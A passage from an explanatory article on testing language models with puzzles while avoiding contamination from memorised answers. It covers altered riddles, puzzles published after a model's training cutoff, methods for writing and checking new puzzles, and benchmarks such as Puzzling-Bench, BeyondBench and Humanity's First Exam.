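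The reference answer, the first room, is questionable even here. It is justified by the altered text's placing the fires in a fireplace. *The Riddle Riddle* includes a cleaner version of the puzzle, in which the first room is empty.

The best model on *PHANTOM RECALL*, o3, solved 59.7% of the altered puzzles, and GPT-4o solved 29.5%. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues write that the models were nearly perfect on the original puzzles and did worse than people on the altered ones. They don't report the models' scores on the originals or people's scores on the altered puzzles, so the size of the models' drop is unknown.

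To control for vague questions, the researchers rewrote 43 of the altered puzzles to allow fewer answers. In one, a man calls his dog across a river on a hot, rainy day, and the dog arrives without using the bridge or getting any fur wet. The river is frozen in the familiar version, but here the intended answer is that the dog is bald. The rewritten question asks which of these two explanations is more likely. This rules out other explanations, but the solver still needs a new trick, so a wrong answer may reflect a failure to find that trick as much as interference from the remembered answer. The paper gives no separate scores for the rewritten questions.

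Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also tried a prompt that told models not to use memorised solutions or assume a "standard" interpretation. It raised the accuracy of five open models by 4.7 to 10.1 points. Some of the failures therefore came from how the models interpreted the question, but most remained even with the prompt.

An altered puzzle can also leave the old answer valid. For example, a cowboy who arrives on Sunday and leaves on Monday may still own a horse called Sunday. Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept one answer per riddle, but after finding such cases they also accepted the alternatives in their main results. The models' scores dropped somewhat more under the original, stricter marking.

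At least one altered puzzle seems to have a valid answer that is marked wrong. In the original, two fathers and two sons catch three fish and have one each, which works if they are a grandfather, a father and a son. In the altered version they catch four fish, and the only answer marked correct is that there are four people. But three people could also have one fish each, with one left over.

### Alice's brothers and sisters

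The Alice in Wonderland problem is a newer puzzle in which only the numbers change. If Alice has N brothers and M sisters, how many sisters does Alice's brother have? The answer is M + 1, because Alice is his sister too. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, gave models four versions with different small numbers and ran each version at least 30 times. GPT-4 was right nearly every time with one pair of numbers and almost never with another.

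Control problems keep the first sentence but change the question, to isolate the step that caused the failures. One question is how many brothers Alice's sister has (N), another is how many siblings Alice has (N + M), and a third is how many girls there are in total (M + 1). Models that had almost always failed the original problem did well on all of these.

The question about girls is the most useful control because it has the same answer as the original. A model that gets it right can read the sentence, recognise that Alice is a girl and add one. If it still fails the original, the error must come from having to look at the family from the brother's side. The controls don't explain why the error depends on the particular numbers.

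The researchers also found signs that a model was recalling the problem from training. They had made the problem public in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June, solved nearly every version of it, even with Bob in place of Alice. But the model did badly on a very similar problem about both Alice and Bob, which the researchers had not yet released. They suspected that the published problem had entered the model's training data. To test whether training on the problem could cause this pattern, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on examples of it. Llama's accuracy rose from near zero to nearly 100% on most versions of the published problem but stayed low on the unreleased one.

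This experiment shows that training on the problem can produce the pattern, but not that it did so in Claude's case. The problem had been public for only about a month when the model came out, which left little time for it to enter the training data. The unreleased version may also be harder, since other models' scores changed between the two versions too.

### Models that reason before answering

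Most of these results come from models that answered without much preliminary reasoning. Fascendini and colleagues report using no extended reasoning with any model, but they explicitly switched it off only for Qwen3.5 and left the others at their default settings. Malek and colleagues class Gemini 2.5 Pro as a model that thinks before it answers, so the two Gemini Pro models may have reasoned anyway. That could help explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro did so well, although Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only 47% of the altered riddles.

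Reasoning generally seems to help. On *PHANTOM RECALL*, o3 solved 48 puzzles that GPT-4o failed, and GPT-4o solved only 3 that o3 failed, though reasoning may not account for the whole difference between the two models. On a variant of Alice's problem about friends instead of siblings, reasoning models clearly beat ordinary ones, but the accuracy of many still varied a lot with the numbers in the puzzle. One 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning, scored 94.3% on a set of competition mathematics problems but 0.3% on Alice's friends.

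A reasoning model can also return to the familiar solution as it reasons. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) found this in o3 and Qwen3-32B on altered versions of competition problems and of famous puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. It reports that models sometimes interpreted a changed condition correctly and then overrode it.

Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, tested eight pairs of models, one of each pair with reasoning and one without. One of their problems reverses the Monty Hall puzzle. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant should switch. In their version, the doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and the prize, a "golden" sheep. The host, who can't tell the sheep apart, chooses another door with a sheep behind it and opens it, and the sheep turns out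 to be the ordinary one.

If the contestant's door hides the golden sheep, the host was certain to reveal the ordinary one. If it hides the car, he had a one-in-two chance of doing so, and if it hides the ordinary sheep, he could not have revealed it. All three cases were equally likely at the start, so the golden sheep is behind the contestant's door with probability 1 / (1 + ½) = 2/3. The contestant should stay, but several models gave the famous answer, which is to switch.

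Avena and colleagues also disguised classic paradoxes while keeping their structure, and average accuracy fell by more than 20%. Models without reasoning did worst. Some of the stronger models still recognised the original puzzle, so the drop may understate how much they relied on the original.

The *GPT vs Opus frontier model reasoning benchmark report* (2026) covers the newest models in any of these tests, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. It uses one person's homemade set of 94 short questions, including altered riddles, from May 2026. Six runs with reasoning on scored 92 or 93 out of 94, but the exact scores deserve some caution because the author widened the accepted answers along the way. GPT-5.4 scored 93 at its highest reasoning effort, compared with 43.3% on the altered riddles of Fascendini and colleagues. The questions differ, but the contrast suggests that reasoning removes much of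 the interference. None of these tests covers models released after May 2026.

GPT-5.4's one mistake was on a question that wasn't based on an old riddle. The question asked whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away, and the model said to walk. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) tested seven models on this question, and six preferred walking. When the researchers hid the distance, every model moved towards driving. A short distance suggests walking whether or not a model has seen the question. A tempting wrong answer to an altered riddle may have a similar cause, so a tester needs further evidence, such as the completion test or a change of setting, before blaming memory.

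A near-perfect score on altered riddles means that remembered answers rarely mislead the model. It is weak evidence of skill on unfamiliar problems, because most altered riddles need hardly any reasoning once they are read carefully. With reasoning on at medium effort, GPT-5.4 also had the best score, 84%, on Avena and colleagues' 20 counterintuitive probability problems, many of them adapted from lesser-known sources or newly written.

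## Puzzles published after a model's training cutoff

Puzzle sites, newspapers and mathematics contests publish new puzzles all the time, and nearly all of them are dated. A tester can therefore sort existing puzzles by whether they were first published before or after the model's training cutoff, the date after which the developer says it collected no more training data. The training data may include solutions to the earlier puzzles, but not to the later ones. With this method, the tester doesn't have to pay people to write a matching set of new puzzles, as Scale AI did for GSM1k.

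Training cutoffs differ between models. *Darmok* (2026), which describes a system for solving cryptic crosswords, lists a cutoff of 30 September 2024 for GPT-5, 31 January 2026 for Claude Fable 5 and 30 April 2026 for GPT-6 Astra. A crossword from March 2026 was therefore new to GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5, but GPT-6 Astra may have seen it in training.

*Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) was an early comparison of how GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo performed on problems published before and after their training cutoff. Neither model solved any problem published after the cutoff on Project Euler, a site for mathematical programming problems. On problems from the contest site Codeforces, the link between a problem's presence on GitHub and the models' success changed significantly at the cutoff. This is better evidence of recall than a lower score, since harder problems could lower the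 score but would not obviously change that link. The paper acknowledges that an unmeasured change in the problems over time may have contributed.

Later studies disagree about whether scores fall. *Leveraging Online Olympiad-Level Math Problems for LLMs Training and Contamination-Resistant Evaluation* (Mahdavi et al., 2025) found that models did significantly worse on newer problems from a mathematics forum, and suggests that the models had seen the older ones. *InteractBench* (2026) found no sudden drop at any date for six models on programming problems. But it plots the average score on all problems from a given year onwards, which could easily hide a sudden drop. If a model solved 80% of the problems from each of eight years and 60% from each of the next two, the plotted average would fall gradually, from 76% for the first year onwards to 70% for the seventh, 67% for the eighth and 60%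 for the ninth.

### Puzzling-Bench

People who post puzzles on Puzzling Stack Exchange nearly always know the answer already, and they mark the correct reply as accepted. In *PUZZLING-BENCH*, Sharma, Li and colleagues (2026) used a copy of the whole site from 30 June 2026, with 30,526 questions going back to 2014. They removed 2,694 that moderators had closed and 4,055 without a usable accepted answer. The remaining 23,777 include riddles, ciphers, logic grids, wordplay and recreational mathematics, and a third have an image in the question.

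The main test uses 255 text-only puzzles with short answers. Sharma and colleagues drew 200 at random from the 9,508 that qualified, and added all 56 qualifying puzzles posted since 1 May 2026, one of which they had already drawn. They switched off the models' tools, so no model could look up the answer on the site. A program compared each reply with the reference answer, and if the two didn't match, Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether they meant the same thing. This judge decided about half of the correct answers, but replacing it with either of two other models changed no score by more than 1.6 points. (The community's answers have their own faults, and about 5% of the puzzles have more than one valid answer.)

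GPT-6.1 Sol scored highest of the nine models, at 74.8%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.1%. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored lowest, at 28.3%. At least one model solved 91% of the 193 puzzles that all nine attempted without a technical failure. Only three of the 17 puzzles that no model solved were riddles, although riddles made up more than a third of the 193.

Two side experiments provide some evidence about recall, though they were run for other purposes. Forty of the 255 puzzles came with hints from the puzzle writers. Without the hints, GPT-6.1 Sol's score on these fell from 55.3% to 44.7%, and Opus 5.5's from 50% to 35%. A model that remembered the answer shouldn't need a hint. But these drops amount to only four and six puzzles, and between two identical runs, about ten of the other puzzles went from right to wrong and about ten from wrong to right.

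In the second experiment, Sharma and colleagues withheld the image from 100 picture puzzles, and GPT-6.1 Sol still solved 28.1%. If it had been recalling the answers, it should have done better on old puzzles, but it solved 25.5% of those from 2020 or earlier and 31.6% of those published after its training cutoff. They conclude that the text alone was enough to solve the puzzles it got right. The comparison included only 20 new puzzles, so it could have missed a moderate amount of recall.

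### How far scores fell on the newest puzzles

All nine models did worse on the 56 newest puzzles than on those from 2020 or earlier.

| Model | Stated cutoff | 2020 or earlier (%) | May and June 2026 (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | June 2026 | 56.5 | 32.0 | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | By 30 April 2026 | 54.9 | 36.5 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | June 2026 | 49.7 | 33.9 | 16 |
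| GPT-6.1 Sol | By 30 April 2026 | 76.7 | 66.7 | 10 |
| Kimi K3 | By 30 April 2026 | 63.6 | 53.5 | 10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | By 30 April 2026 | 29.6 | 19.6 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | By 30 April 2026 | 63.6 | 56.0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | By 30 April 2026 | 61.3 | 53.6 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | June 2026 | 66.7 | 60.7 | 6 |

The standard error of each drop is about 8 points, and only the three largest drops are more than twice their standard error. Two of these are for Grok 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose stated cutoffs are in June 2026, so their training data may include some of the "new" puzzles. The third, for Claude Sonnet 5, is about 2.4 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a difference that large in about 2% of comparisons, but six models had early enough cutoffs, so the probability of at least one such difference among them could be as high as 11%.

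Even a real drop might come from harder puzzles rather than recall. Sharma and colleagues say that they can't separate exposure to the old puzzles from a change in difficulty, and a simple calculation supports this. Suppose the only difference is that the new puzzles are harder, so that every model's odds of solving a new puzzle are 0.62 times its odds of solving an old one (a factor chosen to fit the data). Sonnet 5 would then score 43% on the new puzzles, compared with its actual 36.5%, and the other five models with earlier cutoffs would all score within about 4 points of their actual results. The standard error of a score on the new puzzles is about 7 points, so greater difficulty alone could explain all six results.

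The larger drops also don't show that weaker models memorised more. If the old and new puzzles were equally hard, the earlier formula would put the recalled share at 30% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 29% for Sonnet 5, even though Sonnet 5's drop is nearly twice as large.

The scores before the cutoff slightly favour the recall explanation. If puzzles had been getting steadily harder, scores should have declined steadily too, but six of the nine models did better on the 36 puzzles from 2021 to April 2026 than on the older ones. Recall would produce level scores followed by a fall at the cutoff. But 36 puzzles is a small sample, and in a longer run, Sonnet 5 solved 52.6% of 749 puzzles from 2020 or earlier and only 43.1% of 130 from 2021 to 2024. Scores can therefore drop by nearly 10 points even among puzzles published before a model's cutoff.

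The site supplied about 2,600 of the collected puzzles a year until 2020 but only 1,027 in 2025, and the people who still post there may write different kinds of puzzles. The new puzzles are also probably easier, because a puzzle from June 2026 is in the collection only if somebody solved it by the end of that month, while solvers had years to work on the old ones.

More puzzles would make it easier to distinguish a real drop in scores from chance, but would not rule out the possibility that the newer puzzles are harder. Detecting a drop of 10 points takes roughly 290 puzzles in each group, and at 56 every two months, the site would need about ten months to supply 290 new ones.

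### ReasoningWeekly and puzzles about the news

The American radio network NPR has broadcast the Sunday Puzzle since 1987. Its host, Will Shortz, gives listeners a challenge to solve during the week. Most challenges involve wordplay and general knowledge. One asks for a seven-letter food that becomes two synonyms when its first letter moves to the fifth position (*brisket* gives *risk* and *bet*). *PhD Knowledge Not Required* (Wu, Lucchetti and colleagues, 2025) turned thirteen years of transcripts into a benchmark of 594 challenges. The final version, *ReasoningWeekly* (2025), has 613.

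OpenAI's o1 scored highest in early 2025, at 61%, followed by o3-mini at 48% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 45%. These models are now old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

Wu and colleagues thought the models had quite likely trained on the transcripts. They compared scores on challenges from before and after December 2024 and found no statistically significant difference (p = 0.129). This is weak evidence that recall had no effect. The programme sets only one challenge a week, so the later group was small. The test used each model's change in score as one observation, and the published result corresponds to nine models. Since all the models faced the same few later challenges, an easy month could have raised all their scores and hidden an effect of recall.

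New general-knowledge puzzles may also depend on new facts. One challenge from the programme asks for a prominent film from the previous year, 2013, with the initials W.W. The answer is *The Wolf of Wall Street*. A model with a 2012 cutoff would probably fail this puzzle whether or not it had memorised earlier ones. Before comparing scores, a tester should therefore remove new puzzles that require knowledge of recent events, or at least count them separately.

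### How far to trust a stated cutoff

A puzzle published after a model's stated training cutoff may still be in its training data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that the stated cutoff may cover only pre-training, and that the real one may be up to a few months later because developers go on to collect other data, such as users' preferences between answers. Asking the model is not a reliable way to find the real cutoff. A version of GPT-4o from August 2024 gave its cutoff as October 2023, matching OpenAI's documentation, and denied knowledge of anything later, but the denial may only reflect how OpenAI trained it to answer.

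The real cutoff can also be earlier than the stated one. *LLMLagBench* (2025) estimates cutoffs from models' answers to questions about dated events. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, it found that reliable knowledge ended in September 2023, although it gives the company's stated cutoff as July 2024. The model gave its own cutoff as September 2021. When the real cutoff is earlier, the new puzzles are still valid, but the old group includes some puzzles that the model wasn't trained on, which makes the effect of recall look smaller.

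Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, add that outsiders can hardly tell whether a developer has kept training a model on newer data. They prefer puzzles that a program can generate without limit at the same difficulty, such as messages encoded by shifting every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet.

The safest dividing line is the model's release date, since a model can't have trained on a puzzle that appeared after its release (unless the developer updates it later). Of the six models with earlier cutoffs in the Puzzling-Bench comparison, only Claude Haiku 4.5, from October 2025, came out before all 56 new puzzles. Its drop of 10 points is about 1.6 standard errors. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 is dated 30 June 2026, the same day as the copy of the site. The company is unlikely to have trained it on many puzzles from the preceding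 two months, but the dates alone don't rule this out.

The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, may have seen some of the puzzles from May if it shares training data with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI documented GPT-6.1 Sol in an addendum to GPT-6 Astra's system card. According to OpenAI's summary, its crawler collected pages for GPT-6 Astra up to about May 2026, which is later than the cutoff that *Darmok* records.

### Contests, and human scores as a check on difficulty

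*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of these doubts by testing models within hours or days of a mathematics contest. A developer would need much longer to add the problems to a model's training data. *MathArena* marks the scores of models released after a contest as possibly contaminated.

Unlike Puzzling Stack Exchange, contests also have records of how well people did each year. Balunovic and colleagues used these records to compare the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME, a qualifying contest for the US mathematical olympiad. If contestants at a given rank scored higher in 2024, the 2024 problems were probably easier, and a model of the same strength should score higher on them too. Even after adjusting for this difference in difficulty, most models scored 10 to 20 points higher than expected on the 2024 problems, and one early reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview,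 scored nearly 60 points higher.

The same comparison for HMMT, a less famous contest, showed a much smaller gap. Balunovic and colleagues suggest that HMMT problems are less likely to be in training data. Both comparisons used editions one year apart, so the difference between their results is better evidence of recall than the AIME result alone. This evidence is still not conclusive, because each edition had only 30 problems and a problem that is hard for people may be easy for a model.

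### Near-copies of new contest problems

Contest organisers check their problems for originality, but a problem written for a contest can still resemble one already online. Balunovic and colleagues used OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web, to look for earlier versions of the 2025 problems. They found similar ones for 8 of the 30 AIME problems and 1 of the 30 HMMT problems. Most were on mathematics question-and-answer sites. The one similar to the HMMT problem, about the longest path along the edges of a 3 × 3 grid, was on Puzzling Stack Exchange.

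The first AIME problem asks for the sum of all bases b greater than 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. In base b these numbers are b + 7 and 9b + 7, and a page on Quora had already asked in which bases the first divides the second. The solution takes one line:

9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56

So b + 7 must divide 56. Since b is greater than 9, b + 7 can only be 28 or 56, which makes b 21 or 49, and the sum is 70. A model that remembered a solution to the Quora question would only have to recognise the same question in different notation and add the two numbers.

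Balunovic and colleagues say that these were mostly easier problems and didn't affect the overall results. This is clearly right for the strongest models. GPT-5 averaged 95%, or 28.5 of the 30 AIME problems, so even if it had recalled all eight near-copies, it would still have solved at least 20.5 of the other 22. But near-copies could in principle account for the whole score of a weak model such as the smallest version of DeepSeek R1, which has 1.5 billion parameters and averaged 20%, or 6 problems.

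Puzzling-Bench has no comparable check, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some new posts may be variants of older puzzles. One puzzle in their test asks what is the beginning of eternity and the end of time and space. A user posted it as new in the site's early years, but it is a well-known old riddle, and all nine models gave the answer, the letter E.

### How new puzzles become old

A post-cutoff puzzle stays new only until developers collect training data again, and it may not be new even at first. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a developer may have private access to material before its public date. It recommends recording dates with every result so that testers can sort the problems again for each model. The date must also be that of the problem itself, because a programming task may come from a repository that is years older.

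The 56 new puzzles in Puzzling-Bench already have public answers on the site, and Sharma and colleagues have published the whole collection, with the models' replies, on Hugging Face. These puzzles count as old for any model whose developer collects training data after that release.

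## How to write and check puzzles that have no published solution

A tester who relies on dated puzzles has to take whatever people post. The difficulty can drift, some answers are wrong, and the solutions usually become public within days. Writing new puzzles avoids these problems, but the tester then has to do the checking that a contest committee or forum users would otherwise do.

### The procedure

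1. Write the puzzle. Start from a rule or an idea instead of a published puzzle, and draft it without a chatbot, since the conversation may end up in training data.
2. Search for earlier versions. Search for the wording first, especially unusual phrases and numbers. Then describe the puzzle in general terms and search for that, because an old puzzle with the same solution may tell a different story. Typing the full text into an online service gives the puzzle away, so the general description is also the safer thing to search for.
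3. Prove that the answer is unique. List every case, or have a program do it. Riddles and wordplay allow no such proof, so the writer can only collect rival answers and reword the question until they no longer fit.
4. Have people solve it unaided. They should not see the intended answer, and they should say whether they have met the puzzle before.
5. Fix the marking rule. Decide before any model answers what to do about equivalent forms, partly correct replies and refusals.
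6. Keep the answer private. Store it apart from the question and tell as few people as possible. (The next section covers encrypted answers and limits on what AI companies retain.)
7. Test. Turn off web search, record the exact version of each model, and ask each question several times. Test all the models within a short period, since every run sends the questions to the companies.
8. Publish and retire. Release the puzzles, answers and replies so that others can check the marking, and stop using the set to test later models.

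A search can't prove that a puzzle is new, as the Erdős problems showed, but it can catch near-copies. For example, a 2025 contest problem about number bases closely resembled an earlier Quora question. A search by wording alone might have missed that question because its notation was different.

People who solve the puzzle unaided can find mistakes that its writer overlooked. For *VRIQ*, a set of 1,391 picture puzzles like those in IQ tests, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis (2026) had two people solve each puzzle independently and kept it only if both agreed on a single correct answer. For the puzzles with pictures of real objects, they also looked for shortcuts, such as an answer option that stands out even to someone who hasn't found the rule. Agreement between two solvers is weaker than a proof, since both may overlook the same alternative. It therefore helps to ask them whether any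 other answer would fit.

Some of the *VRIQ* puzzles come from public aptitude tests and civil service exams. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues changed the shapes, numbers or orientation in these puzzles but kept the rules, and they acknowledge that models may have seen the originals. They ran their more detailed experiments only on newly written questions. Labelling each puzzle's origin, as they did, lets other researchers also limit their experiments to new questions.

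### A worked example

Three islanders are each either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. A says, "Exactly one of us is a knave." B says, "C and I are the same type." C says, "A is a knave." What type is each islander?

If each of three people is either a knight or a knave, there are eight cases. A case is possible only if every knight's statement is true and every knave's statement is false.

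| A | B | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Knight | Knight | Impossible: A is a knight but A's statement is false |
| Knight | Knight | Knave | Impossible: B is a knight but B's statement is false |
| Knight | Knave | Knight | Impossible: C is a knight but C's statement is false |
| Knight | Knave | Knave | Impossible: A is a knight but A's statement is false |
| Knave | Knight | Knight | Impossible: A is a knave but A's statement is true |
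| Knave | Knight | Knave | Impossible: B is a knight but B's statement is false |
| Knave | Knave | Knight | Possible |
| Knave | Knave | Knave | Impossible: B is a knave but B's statement is true |

The only answer is that A and B are knaves and C is a knight. There is also a quicker way to find it. If B is a knight, C is the same type, so C is a knight. If B is a knave, C is not the same type, so C is still a knight. C is therefore telling the truth, so A is a knave. A's statement is false, so A can't be the only knave, and the other must be B.

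Even if nobody has published these three statements together, the puzzle is only at level 3 of the four levels of novelty. The standard method for such puzzles is to check every case, which a few lines of code can do. A correct answer from a model is some evidence that it can apply this method to new statements, but not that it could have found the method itself.

It may also have guessed. A blind guess at all three types is right one time in eight. A solver who notices only that C's statement makes A and C opposite types has four cases left, so a guess is right one time in four. With three such puzzles, a blind guesser would get everything right only one time in 512. A marker who gave credit for each islander separately would give a blind guesser half marks on average.

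### Generating puzzles by program

A program can produce millions of puzzles like this. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, ICLR 2026) generates new problems for 44 types of task in 117 variations. They range in difficulty from arithmetic on lists of numbers to Sudoku, logic grids and placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. The researchers claim that the benchmark resists contamination because each task has far more possible problems than any fixed dataset could hold, a program can verify every answer, and the generator can restate a problem in a new form with the same structure.

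The number of possible problems protects only against exact copies. Each task has more than 10¹⁵ problems, and the 2025 preprint of *BeyondBench* assumes that a training set contains fewer than 10¹². The chance that a particular test problem is in the training set is then below one in a thousand. More generally, for n test problems, N training problems and M possible problems, the preprint gives:

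chance of at least one exact copy = 1 − e^(−nN/M)

The puzzle about A, B and C may not be new. If each speaker can make one of 20 short statements, there are at most 20³ = 8,000 such puzzles. If a developer generated 10,000 of them at random for training, the formula above gives a probability of 1 − e^(−1.25), or about 71%, that any particular one was included. Puzzles with eight speakers are much less likely to have been included, because there are about 10²⁴ of them by Xie and colleagues' estimate.

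The guarantee is weaker in practice for two reasons. First, Srivastava and colleagues count combinations of settings and random seeds (the numbers from which a program derives its random choices), but different seeds can produce the same problem. Second, they claim more than 10³⁰ problems for each hard task, which is far more than changing the start and goal can produce in their Tower of Hanoi task. In this puzzle, the solver moves disks between pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. They use up to eight disks for models with an output limit of 32,000 tokens. On three pegs, eight disks have 3⁸ = 6,561 legal arrangements, which gives about 43 million pairs of a start and a goal, so the problems would have to differ in other ways to reach 10³⁰.

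The preprint also reports using seed 42 in every experiment so that others could reproduce the results. Because the generator is public, a developer could produce the same problems and train on them. A tester who wants new problems should choose another seed and keep it secret until the test is over.

Programs have a clearer advantage in checking answers. A solver either confirms that a problem has exactly one solution or lists all its solutions, and the marker accepts any on the list. A model that finds an unusual but valid arrangement of queens therefore gets credit, whereas marking against Braingle's single published answers penalised valid alternatives. The generator also leaves out problems whose shortest solution exceeds a model's output limit.

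None of the guarantees rules out that a model has practiced on the same types of puzzle. All ten hard tasks are well-known types, and a developer can use a similar generator to make millions of Sudoku grids or logic puzzles and train a model on them. Only an unfamiliar type of puzzle tests whether the model can find a method as well as carry one out.

A small change to the island puzzle shows the difference. Suppose every islander changes type at midnight. A and B make their statements in the evening, and C waits until the next morning to say, "A was a knave yesterday." B's statement still implies that C was a knight in the evening. By morning C has become a knave and is lying, so A was a knight. A was therefore right that there was exactly one knave that evening, and it must have been B. A solver who follows the practised steps from "C is a knight" to "A is a knave" gets this wrong. Even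 so, the new puzzle is fairly close to the familiar type. A search by method should turn up published puzzles with characters who lie only on certain days.

Low scores on generated puzzles are still informative, because they show that whatever practice the models had was not enough. On the hard tasks in *BeyondBench*, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 56.21%, Qwen2.5-72B 33.37% and Llama 3.3 70B 27.16%, though these models are now old. A high score is harder to interpret, particularly if the model could run code. A model with tools can write a program that checks every case, which is a useful skill but not the same as working through the deductions. Without tools, GPT-5's overall accuracy fell by 16.81%, and the accuracy of GPT-5 nano, its smallest version, fell by 43.95%.

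Writing puzzles by hand is slower and more expensive than generating them with a program. GSM1k, for example, cost about $150 for each problem in the final set. But people can invent types of puzzle for which no generator exists. A tester can also combine the two approaches by inventing a new rule and having a program generate and check puzzles that use it. The rule then has to stay secret as well as the answers, because a developer who knows it can generate unlimited practice material.

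### SimpleBench

SimpleBench is a hand-written set of more than 200 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. Solving them requires understanding space, time and social behaviour, and many contain trick wording. According to the *SimpleBench* page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the writers wanted questions that were relatively easy for people but challenging for the models of the time.

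The human baseline of 83.7% comes from only 225 answers, 25 from each of nine people. Even if all nine were equally good, the 95% interval would run from about 79% to 89%.

Models soon improved on these questions. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 41.7%, and by November 2025 Gemini 3 Pro Preview led SimpleBench with 76.4%. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 led the 8 September 2026 leaderboard with 86.6%, followed by GPT-6 Astra Pro with 86.5%, but Tabbit, a browser company, could not recheck the original figures. Both scores are above the human average but within its margin of error. SimpleBench's website has crossed out its statement that people outperform every tested model.

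This rise could come from better reasoning, practice on trick questions, or exposure to these particular questions, some of which are public. Separating these explanations would take a second set of questions in the same style that no model has seen, as GSM1k was for GSM8K.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) followed the procedure more closely. Google DeepMind released this set of 544 simple questions on 24 November 2026. In one, the model has to count how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers collected failures that people had posted on social media, sorted them by the ability involved, and wrote new questions for each ability.

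Humanity's First Exam groups its questions into 136 families of four. Each family has one original question and three variants with different wording, objects or layout but the same logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). To pass a family, a model has to answer all four questions correctly on four attempts each, for a total of 16 correct answers.

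The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, but on average they passed only 85.8% of families. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on single attempts and 92.4% on families. If its errors were spread at random, it would pass only about 70% of families (0.978¹⁶), so its errors must be concentrated in a few families. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7% of families, and the weakest of the 18 models passed 18.6%.

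The families also provide some protection against recall, since remembering the answer to one question doesn't give a model the answers to the other three. But the results are better evidence about consistency and visual perception than about reasoning. More than half of the questions include an image, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misperceiving an image, for example by miscounting objects.

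### Keeping only the questions that models fail

Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. This is a mild filter, because it gives the models 20 chances to make a mistake. A question that every model answers correctly 98% of the time still has about a 33% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰) of passing the filter.

A stricter filter can distort the results badly. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving each of 1,000 puzzles, and the writer keeps only the 100 or so that it fails on its single attempt. The model's recorded score on these is zero, but it would solve about 90 of them if it tried again. The tester should therefore never report results from the attempts used to choose the puzzles. If the puzzles vary in difficulty, the filter also leaves a harder set than the writer started with. Even with new attempts, a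 tester who compares this set with old puzzles can then wrongly conclude that the model did better on the old ones because it recalled their solutions.

Selecting questions that people solve has the opposite effect. Faisal reports that each original question in the final set was answered correctly by at least three of four human raters, and that the raters averaged 90.8%. If the same answers were used both to select the questions and to calculate that average, the average is too high. For example, four people with an 80% chance each of solving any given question would average 87.5% on the questions that at least three of them got right. Choosing questions that models fail and people solve therefore exaggerates the difference between them by lowering the models' scores and raising people's.

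The choice of models for the filter may also affect the ranking. Kelly and colleagues used two models from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If new models share weaknesses with older ones from the same company, this choice put Google and Anthropic at a slight disadvantage, but we can't tell whether it changed the order of the top models.

Perhaps the most serious problem is that the filter also selects puzzles with wrong reference answers. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate puzzles have a wrong reference answer, and a model solves 90% of the other 950. It will fail about 95 of those, and it will also be marked wrong on all 50 faulty puzzles if it never gives the mistaken answer. A writer who keeps only the puzzles marked wrong ends up with about 145, of which about 34% are faulty, compared with 5% at the start.

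This may have happened in Humanity's Last Exam, an earlier test of expert knowledge whose makers accepted only questions leading models had failed. Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam* reports that the research organisation FutureHouse investigated the text-only chemistry and biology questions in 2025 and suggested that about 30% of the answers could be wrong. The benchmark's team partly replicated this finding. The filter is probably not the only cause, because specialist questions are hard to check.

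The simplest approach is to keep every puzzle that passes the human checks, however well models do on it. If the set turns out too easy, the writer can filter it with models that will not take part in the comparison, and report how many puzzles this removed. New people should then solve any puzzle that all the models failed, since those are the most likely to be faulty.

### When the answers get out

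Even a good set of puzzles eventually stops being useful, and many testers try to delay this by publishing only some of the questions. Rojas reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (2026) that 112 of the exam's 544 questions are public and the other 432 are private. Google is also running a competition until 15 December for new everyday questions that models get wrong. These will help to replace old questions, but the competition will again select for questions that models fail.

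A tester can also compare scores on the public and private parts to check for recall of the public one. Humanity's Last Exam has a private set for this purpose, according to Scale Labs, which hosts a leaderboard for the exam. Humanity's First Exam may be too small for this comparison. If its public questions form complete families, there are only 28 families, and a pass rate of about 86% would have a standard error of nearly 7 points, so only a large amount of recall would be noticeable.

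Private questions also lose some of their value when a developer tests many versions of a model on them and releases the one with the highest score. This fits the model to the test, even if nobody at the company has read any of the questions.

### Web search during a test

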